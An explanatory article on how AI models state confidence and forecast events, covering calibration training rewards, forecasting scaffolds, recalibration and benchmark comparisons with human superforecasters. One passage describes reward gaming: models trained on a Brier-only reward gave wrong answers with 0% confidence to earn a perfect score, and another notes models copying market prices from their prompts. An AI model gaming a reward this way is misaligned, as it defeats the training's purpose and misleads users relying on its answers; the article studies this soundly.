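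Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict the next token of existing text. This training uses the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, so it rewards calibrated next-token probabilities. Developers then train the model to chat, partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly, and this can undo some of the calibration. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and noticeably less so afterwards.

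One early approach was to ask the model to write its probability as a number. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Tian and colleagues showed in 2023 that the written probabilities of chat-trained models could be better calibrated than their next-word probabilities, though a simple request still produced overconfident numbers.

Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, often with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has two candidate answers, with a 60% and a 40% chance of being right, and gives the first with probability p. Its expected reward is

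0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which is highest when p is 1. As *SanSi* (2026) explains, such a reward trains the answer and not the probability. The model learns to give the first answer every time, so its next-word probability approaches 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. A written percentage has no effect on the reward at all. Xi and colleagues add that a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and that declining to answer costs as much as an error.

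Damani and colleagues, in a 2025 method called RLCR, changed the reward to include the written confidence q. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula, in which c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If the model gives the answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it scores 0.36 on average by writing 60% and 0.20 by writing 100%. In general, an answer with probability π of being right scores at most π² on average, which happens when the model writes q = π. The answer with a 40% chance can score at most 0.16 on average, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer that is more likely to be right.

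Both parts of the reward matter. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, −(q − c)², a model could get the perfect score of 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer and writing 0%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports what looks like this failure. Models trained on the Brier score alone gave right answers less than 2% of the time, with an expected calibration error below 0.01. Rewarding correctness but replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score would not reliably prevent this, because the 60% answer would then earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

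Developers can train a model to forecast events by scoring its forecasts against the actual outcomes and using the scores as rewards. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about past news events, giving it only information from before each outcome. The model made eight forecasts per question, and training made it more likely to reason as it had for the better-scoring ones.

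Training with the Brier score as the reward lowered the model's Brier score on 965 new questions from 0.186 to 0.165. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.204. The logarithmic reward produced the best calibration, cutting the expected calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043. A rule that is most sensitive to differences near 50% reduced the error only to 0.095, although it is also strictly proper. A proper rule makes the true probability the best report, but a limited amount of training may not teach the model to report it. Most of the five rules had only one training run, so small differences between them may be chance.

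Another approach is to train the model to write the number that a probe would give. Xi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.542 to 0.113 on kinds of questions absent from the training. Cacioli instead trained a small model to write the share of ten attempts that were correct. It learned to write almost only 5% and 95%. Answers marked 95% were right 77% of the time, and those marked 5% were right 22% of the time.

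### From a question to a forecast

An assistant can forecast an event from a single prompt, using only what it learned in training. A forecasting scaffold adds research and several rounds of estimation. In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried two companies' scaffolds on a project by Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the trial.

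The first step is to write a question that can be settled. "Will the project succeed?" is too vague, so Alexander asked for the probability that colds would become half as common by 2040. "Half as common" could still refer to the number of colds or to the number of people who catch one in a given year. According to the scaffold from the company FutureSearch, a real decline might also be hard to prove because the United States does not routinely count colds.

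The scaffold then searches for evidence. After two minutes, FutureSearch's system had read 16 websites and started three sub-agents, which are copies of a model working on parts of the task. It eventually cited 212 sources. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested the value of search with a scaffold built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the Brier score was 0.123 without search, 0.117 when the researchers fixed the search procedure in advance, and 0.114 when the model could choose each search based on earlier results. Search matters more when recent news can change the answer. On 64 live prediction markets, the scaffold scored 0.100 with search. Without search it scored 0.361, which is worse than it would have scored by always answering 50%.

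Base rates give a forecast its starting point. FutureSearch's system cited 50 years of failed attempts at a cold vaccine and noted that even the pandemic lockdowns only modestly reduced one common family of cold viruses. Under the project's own plan, products would take at least five to seven years to reach the market, which left little time for most people to adopt them by 2040.

The model should also consider how the event could happen and how it could fail to. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, the forecasting website Metaculus publishes the prompt it uses for its own test programs. The model first writes down how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes. It then describes one scenario that ends in No and one that ends in Yes. The prompt also includes an instruction to give extra weight to the status quo. The programs run this prompt five times and combine the answers.

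Averaging forecasts from several runs helps because individual runs vary. Suppose two runs give 60% and 80%, which average 70%. If the event happens, the two forecasts have squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, while the 70% forecast has an error of 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the two forecasts have an average error of 0.50, and the 70% forecast has an error of 0.49. The error is 0.01 lower either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts.

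Alur and colleagues scored 0.118 with one run and 0.114 with the average of ten (lower is better). When a model read the ten forecasts and produced its own, the score was 0.117, worse than the average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The score improved to 0.1125 when a supervising model looked for disagreements among the forecasts, searched for facts that might settle them, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident in the change.

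FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to estimate a 7% chance that colds would halve. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how the question's ambiguous wording is read. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040, and AI systems that read the same articles can make the same mistakes. The savings in money and time are clearer, since Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

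For people who use an ordinary assistant, Alexander recommends telling it to think like a superforecaster, rewrite a badly formed question, and check the new wording with the user before answering. Astral Codex Ten cites a Metaculus estimate that a good scaffold is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. But more steps do not guarantee a better forecast, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gains may not justify the extra computing. It cites an audit in which none of eight papers on AI agents reported what their systems cost to run.

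### Recalibrating the result

Many scaffolds recalibrate the forecast as a last step. The confidence that models state in their answers is usually too high, but Alur and colleagues found that event forecasts tend to be too close to 50%. A model may give 60% to an event with a true probability of 85%, or stay at or below 95% because something unexpected might happen. The researchers suspect that chat training causes this caution.

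The usual correction is Platt scaling, which draws a straight line in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the corrected probability p′ comes from

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Forecasts move away from 50% when a is above 1 and toward it when a is below 1, while b shifts all forecasts up or down. Alur and colleagues used a = √3 (about 1.73) and b = 0. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33, whose natural logarithm is 0.847. Multiplying that by 1.73 gives 1.468, which corresponds to odds of 4.34, or a probability of 81%. The same calculation changes 30% to 19%.

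The rain forecaster who said 95% instead of 80% and 2% instead of 8.6% needs the opposite correction, which Platt scaling makes with a = 0.55 and b = −0.23.

On ForecastBench, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This improved the score more than the supervising model did, and it requires no further research. In two quarters of Metaculus's tournaments for forecasting programs, Platt scaling lowered the score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions.

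The right correction depends on the model and the questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted the line to a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the methods of about 40 programs in its spring 2026 tournament. Programs that pushed their forecasts toward 0% or 100% tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.30), and explicit use of base rates made almost no difference (+0.02). None of Metaculus' 33 results, including these two, was statistically significant.

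A user who doesn't know a system's record should therefore be careful about correcting its forecasts. Alur and colleagues' formula would reduce the 7% for the common cold to about 1%, a serious mistake if the 7% was already calibrated.

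## How well do assistants know when their own answers are wrong?

The mortgage buyer's assistant was 90% sure that she could repay early without a fee. That number could be a good guide to accuracy even if it mostly reflects how strongly the assistant favors its reading. Researchers test this with large sets of questions that have known answers.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

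*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers on average and were right 79% of the time. Five were reasoning models and six were ordinary chat models. The questions covered trivia, science, reading comprehension, and logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test. Some required the models to recognize made-up answers as false, and others came from a new test called LifeEval. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

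That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on the science and reading questions, where they did very well. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the questions, since logic puzzles and science questions differ in other ways too. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model estimates the age at death and gives a probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability for that estimate. On average, the models overestimated the probability of being within one year (34.2%, compared with an actual 9.6%) and underestimated the probability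 of being within 20 years (80.5%, compared with an actual 92.0%).

The actual probability fell by 82 points from the easiest version to the hardest, but the stated probability fell by only 46. Any signal that follows accuracy loosely will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. Michael and colleagues think this explains part of the overconfidence. They add that chat training may also contribute if people prefer confident answers.

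The reasoning models' confidence matched their scores much more closely than the chat models' did. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, compared with 66.5% and 52.8% for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, gave nearly the same confidence however hard the question was. But LifeEval is a narrow test, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

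### What this means for an anxious question

People don't ask "how sure are you?" about a random sample of questions. The buyer asks it about the repayment clause because it is hard to follow and a mistake would be expensive. She would not ask it about something as easy as the capital of France.

Underconfidence on easy questions can cancel out overconfidence on hard ones when results are averaged. This happened with the assistant that was calibrated over geography and tax law together but not on tax law alone. A good average in a published test would not help someone who asks only hard questions.

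But a question that is hard for her may be easy for a model, and vice versa. Her anxiety shows that the stakes are high, which is a reason to check the answer but not to think the assistant is overconfident. To judge that, she needs to know whether models often get this kind of question wrong.

The confidence that assistants state can be far higher than their accuracy, especially in models small enough to run on a personal computer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their written confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. On easier tests, the written numbers were, on the whole, about as well calibrated as the models' next-word probabilities.

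### Nine conjectures out of 87

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model on much harder questions. In August 2026, the researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies calculus to curved shapes. The model had to choose open problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. It then worked on them until September 1.

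The researchers left out 13 problems. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, two had a loophole in the wording, and three did not state a clear true-or-false question. Of the other 87, the model solved nine, with proofs checked by the program Lean. Its stated probabilities averaged 0.617, which implied about 54 solutions.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
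|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time and much worse than the 0.093 for always saying 10.3%, the actual success rate.

This was a severe test because the model had to predict whether it would succeed at work it had not started, which is harder than judging an answer it has already written. It also chose the problems itself, and choosing those with the highest estimates tends to select the ones where it overestimated its chances.

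### Bad probabilities can still rank

The table also shows that the model solved a larger share of the problems it rated highly. Khaitan and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher number than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The area was 0.714, based on 9 successes and 78 failures.

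The area depends only on how the forecasts are ranked. Dividing every forecast by six would lower the average to 10.3%, the same as the success rate, and leave the area at 0.714. The Brier score would improve, because miscalibration accounts for about 0.267 of its current 0.351. If the forecasts in each row of the table had equalled that row's success rate, the score would have been 0.083.

That is only slightly better than the 0.093 for the base rate, so the ranking was helpful but weak. With nine successes, a standard approximation puts the area between about 0.52 and 0.91, and the evidence is weaker still because some of the solved problems were closely linked. Even so, a mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have benefited from choosing the 17 that the model rated at 75% or more. They included four of the nine it solved, whereas 17 chosen at random would have included fewer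 than two on average.

Most users can use an assistant's stated confidence to decide which answers to check first. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) provides data for estimating how much this helps. Models answered 41 questions three times each by searching a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a numerical confidence for 118 answers, and it was below 90% for 37 of them. Anyone who checked those 37 would have found 14 of the model's 23 errors.

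The same plan works poorly with GPT-5.6 Sol because a ranking needs numbers that differ, and the model gave only 5 of its 123 answers a probability below 90%. Four of those five were wrong, but so were 22 of the answers it marked 90% or higher. The true error counts are somewhat lower for both models, because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers that were in an unexpected format.

Users need a probability, not just a ranking, to decide when to stop checking or whether an answer is safe enough to act on, because they have to compare it with a threshold. Someone who regularly asks the same kind of question can estimate that probability by keeping a record. If 15 of the last 20 answers marked 95% were right, the next 95% is better read as about 75%.

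### Frontier models in 2026

The best-known confidence figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts. Its leaderboard reports calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than the expected calibration error does. When the exam came out in early 2025, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. According to Scale AI, which built the exam with the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's o1 was right on 8% of the questions with an average confidence of 93%. Its successor, o3, was right on 20% with an average confidence of 55%.

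By autumn 2026, the leading entry on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard answered 54.8% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 points. A model with the same accuracy that gave 94% confidence for every answer would have the same error. The runner-up answered 46.5% correctly, but its calibration error was only 20 points.

These numbers exaggerate what an ordinary user would see. The organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, so the exam is hard by design, and under the hard-easy effect, overconfidence is greater on hard questions. The answer key is also imperfect. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently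 gives the right answer is marked wrong and looks overconfident. The organizers have been revising the questions since.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results depend heavily on the task. The figure for portraits comes from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The figure for documents comes from Sánchez's easier condition, in which the folder held only relevant files, and the figure for conjectures is for the Sol Ultra version of the model.

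| Task | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|
| Spotting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 points |
| Answering from relevant documents | +15.6 points |
| Settling open conjectures | +51.4 points |

There is no general answer to whether an assistant is calibrated, even for one model family. Calibration also differs between models on the same task. When the folder contained only relevant files, Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.5% confidence on the answers it marked 90% or higher, and 94.8% of those answers were right.

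A more accurate model isn't always a better judge of its own answers. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on mathematics, spatial reasoning, word lookup and questions nobody could know the answer to. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, getting 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human tester scored 0.105 while getting only 70.5% right. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the benchmark's score for calibrated guessing.

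Newer versions aren't always more cautious. Anthropic reports that, without sources to consult, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

### How much the wording matters

Most assistants use only a few numbers to rate their confidence. In *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of those answers were right. Yet the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT-5.2, so the variation in their ratings still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

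Changing the scale on which models report their confidence makes some difference. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100, the models' answers stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. A scale of 0 to 20 worked a little better than 0 to 100. On a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 means as well as the model's performance would allow, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79.

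Small changes in wording usually matter less. Equivalent wordings changed the stated confidence only slightly in Meyer and colleagues' test, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also finds it largely stable when only the scale or individual words change. It changes more when assistants are asked to express their confidence in words instead of numbers, particularly in smaller models.

A different kind of question can give a very different impression. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, five small models could answer or pass, earning 1 point for a right answer, losing 2 for a wrong one, and getting 0 for a pass. With a probability p of being right, answering earns

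p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

on average, so passing makes sense only when p is below two thirds. The models had stated at least 90% confidence on 13,121 of 15,000 answers, but they passed on 27% of those. Either the stated confidence or the choice to pass must often have been wrong. Nobody should assume that a large assistant would be this inconsistent, but a user who wants to compare several answers should ask about all of them in the same way.

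### Where the number is informative

An assistant's confidence is most useful on the kinds of questions that models usually answer correctly, as long as the assistant is more confident in some answers than in others. In *ConfidenceBench*, nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 93.7% confidence on multiple-choice science questions and got 92.6% right.

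On trivia questions without answer options, the same model averaged 88.2% confidence but got only 45.9% right. The size of that gap is doubtful. In the same study, another model scored 6.6% on a four-option test, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests that the scoring misread some answers. Still, all four models in the study had their largest calibration error on trivia, and a high confidence figure deserves little trust when an assistant recalls an obscure fact without a source.

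An assistant's stated confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy when an answer has to combine several pieces of information. When Sánchez's folder contained only relevant files, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of 90% or higher. It was right every time when the question was designed to require two linked look-ups, but only two thirds of the time when the question was designed to require five.

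An assistant's confidence can even be higher when it is wrong, if something in the question misleads it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess an author's age, and several mistook the style of the writing for a sign of the writer's age. For five of the models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when they were wrong. When confidence is higher on wrong answers, checking the least confident answers first is worse than checking at random. This was a single unusual task, but a user can't always tell when a question is misleading in this way.

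The assistant's 90% estimate for the mortgage buyer is therefore more reliable if one clause in the contract answers her question. If the answer also depends on a fee schedule, a later amendment and national law, she should trust the estimate less and ask the assistant to show her the passage that supports each step.

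## How accurate are AI forecasts of real events?

To measure the accuracy of event forecasts, such as the mortgage buyer's 65% for a rate cut, researchers have to collect them in advance and wait for the outcomes. On questions that settle within a few months, the best AI systems of late 2026 are about as accurate as the best human forecasters. Most of those systems are specialized programs, though, and the assistant on the buyer's phone is probably some months behind them.

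### Why the test has to wait

Testing a model on past events, for instance by asking it in 2026 to forecast a 2024 election, is quicker than waiting for new ones. However, Xu and colleagues describe two ways in which the answer can leak into such a test. The model's training data may include the result, or the articles researchers give it may contain information from after the supposed forecast date. Telling the model to pretend that it is still 2023 doesn't solve the problem, because nothing ensures that it will ignore what it learned about later events (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-SoccerArena*). A live test stores each forecast, with the time, before anyone knows the outcome.

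Scores on easy and hard questions aren't directly comparable, so live tests either give every forecaster the same questions or adjust the scores for difficulty.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench is a live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts rank among the most accurate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis of its data, reports that each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a crowd's bets or forecasts already give each event a probability. Entrants see that probability, the market price, as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due.

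In an earlier round of ForecastBench results, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). The best model then was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported that it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

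For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't show a clear difference in accuracy between the systems and the superforecasters, but they don't prove that the forecasters are equally good either. The institute adds that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead.

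AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. The institute was less impressed by that result, because dataset questions reward looking up numbers and working out base rates, which computers do well. Market questions more often need judgment about a one-off event. Cassi's system was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions too.

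In Dominus's figures, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market by similar margins on market questions. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better (interval 0.002 to 0.035).

### A human baseline from 2024

Those 39 superforecasters each forecast once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since been answering different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the institute's announcement, compares the result to a race that one of the runners left two years ago. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the objection is sound.

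ForecastBench has to adjust for question difficulty to compare forecasters. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If an event happens after the market gave it 70% and a forecaster gave it 80%, the forecaster's score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. The adjustment could mislead if the market is easier to beat on some sets of questions than on others. Dominus found that forecasters do better relative to the market when its price is near 50%, but correcting for the mix of questions changed the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

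No correction can show how superforecasters would do now that they can use AI for their research. The institute concedes that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomized trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post complained instead that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd is unfair to the model. Both objections have merit, because a median benefits from averaging but not from discussion. The reader's complaint doesn't apply to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

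ForecastBench's choice of questions is harder to defend. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment says its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is little data. Parity on ForecastBench is weak evidence of parity on questions like these.

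### How much comes from the market price

Good Judgment's last objection is that the AI systems may be copying. The institute had itself reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Dominus worked out how much such a copy would score. ForecastBench publishes its results as an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. In August 2026, the scores on market questions were:

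| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The institute's test models produced almost useless forecasts of these events without the price, and even when they were given it, their forecasts were less accurate than the price itself. Index scores can be compared only on the same date, because they also depend on how hard the whole pool of questions is. For example, the superforecasters' score was 80.3 in April and later fell, although their forecasts never changed.

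Dominus then tested 527 entries individually. The market was reliably more accurate than 442 of them, and after a correction for running so many tests, none was reliably more accurate than the market. Before the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters looked better than the market, but chance alone would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than it.

That coincidence looks bad for both Cassi and the superforecasters, but the institute had named Cassi and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests. Dominus therefore considers it fair to read their results without the correction, which gives p-values of 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Cassi was also more accurate than the price, which partially answers the charge that it copied the price, since copying would only have matched the price's accuracy.

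The count of 442 is slightly unfair to the entrants. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price they saw, but ForecastBench's scores use the price ten days later, when the forecasts were due. The later price has a better Brier score, 0.077 against 0.084. The institute told Dominus that the later price is the right standard for entrants with tools, which can look up the current price. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying the older price from the prompt. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

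According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* compared forecasts from an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US central bank decisions since November 2024, the kind of event the mortgage buyer asked about. The AI and the market did equally well, and the AI's explanations cited market prices as a main source. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters kept their probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's probability stayed in the low 90s. The bank did cut rates, but one meeting can't show that 100% was a wise forecast. The test suggests that an assistant with web access may mostly be giving the buyer the market's probability, which is useful if the buyer wouldn't have known where to find it.

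### Professionals against bots

Metaculus's tournaments avoid two of the objections to ForecastBench. Ten professional forecasters and many AI programs, or bots, answer the same questions in the same weeks. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts, so they can't copy them.

Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the ten professionals. The score on each yes-or-no question is

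100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 49%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave it 59.8%, they score about −0.3.

| Season | Professionals' average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
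| January–March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 |

The summer gap of 0.26 points, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The interval in the table is an estimate from that p-value, and it is consistent with either team being several points better. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The large change came earlier, between mid-2025 and the start of 2026.

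In July 2026, Good Judgment could still cite the professionals' large leads at Metaculus to support its view, but the two results published since then do not support it.

Individual professionals still forecast better than individual bots. When Wilson ranked them in one list, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Such rankings depend more on luck than the team comparison does, but they suggest that combining forecasts is much of the reason the bots have drawn level as a team. In spring, the professionals were closer to the truth on 64% of the questions, but the bots nearly made up the difference by winning the rest by larger margins.

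The choice of bots also affects the result. When Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the best ten, the bot team lost to the professionals by 12 points.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting competition with about fifty questions each season, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI system came third. At the start of July, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten places.

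De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, thought in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He has since changed his mind, but he compares the cup results to exhibition matches. Luck has a large effect on results over fifty questions. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were still there partway through the summer, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th.

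### Are the probabilities calibrated?

A forecaster can do well in a tournament and still give probabilities that are regularly too high or too low. Findings on AI forecasts vary with the system and the questions.

The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from the Bridgewater scaffold. Without web search, its Brier score on live prediction markets was 0.361, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%. The uncertainty term in the Brier score is never more than 0.25 and resolution only lowers the score, so miscalibration accounts for at least 0.111. The stated probabilities were therefore off by a typical 33 percentage points or more (the square root of 0.111), far too extreme for the information the model had. Some of this may be bad luck on a small set of questions, but the scaffold did well with search, so the problem was more a failure to allow for missing news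 than a general habit of overconfidence.

Schröder and colleagues found that AI forecasts of football matches were not consistently too high or too low. Seven general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Outcomes occurred about as often as the probabilities implied, with deviations in some ranges. The researchers checked the average of the seven models' probabilities, which could hide opposite errors in individual models. That is unlikely to matter much, because the models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.94. However, a hundred matches are too few to rule out a small bias. Football also offers plenty of past results and betting odds to learn from, so the finding may not hold for events with less data.

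The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. When the rating was relatively high, the outcome rated most likely occurred 73% of the time, compared with 50% when the rating was lowest. The rating was therefore informative, although it was not a calibrated probability.

For *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, had expert forecasters review 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. In one example of underconfidence, from October 2025, the agent estimated the probability that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's mayoral election. It noted that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had typically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

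An audit of the worst forecasts can't establish underconfidence, because it selects them by their outcomes. Another of FutureSearch's examples suggests overconfidence: the agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value, and it lost about 5%. The Bridgewater scaffold with search provides better evidence of underconfidence, because its forecasts on ForecastBench improved when the researchers moved them away from 50%.

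What the audit does show is that a model's final number can contradict its own analysis. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, tried to prevent this by taking the last step away from the model. The model starts with a base rate and judges each piece of evidence on its own, without seeing the rest. A formula then combines the judgments:

final odds = base-rate odds × evidence ratio 1 × evidence ratio 2 × …

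Each ratio measures how much more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. If the base rate is 25% (odds of 1 to 3) and two independent pieces of evidence have ratios of 2 and 3, multiplying the odds by both ratios gives 6 to 3, or a probability of 67%. Given the same evidence, this procedure did better on most measures of accuracy and calibration than asking the model directly for a forecast. Some of the miscalibration in ordinary forecasts therefore probably arises when the model weighs all the evidence together, and a user who reads the reasoning as well as the number may notice it.

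### Near and distant events

Forecasts should improve as an event approaches, by an amount that depends on how much news arrives in the meantime. In Schröder and colleagues' World Cup test, the improvement was tiny. With web access, the models' average score improved by 0.0054 between the opening of each stage and the day before the match, and by another 0.0021 in the last 22 hours. Lower scores are better, and giving each outcome a one-in-three chance scores 0.667. The models scored about 0.51, so the total gain was around 1.5%. Late news about injuries and lineups evidently made little difference.

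Ten days made more difference on ForecastBench's market questions, where the newer prices had a Brier score about 9% lower than the older ones. This result is for markets, not AI systems, but an AI forecast that relies on a market price will go out of date at least as fast.

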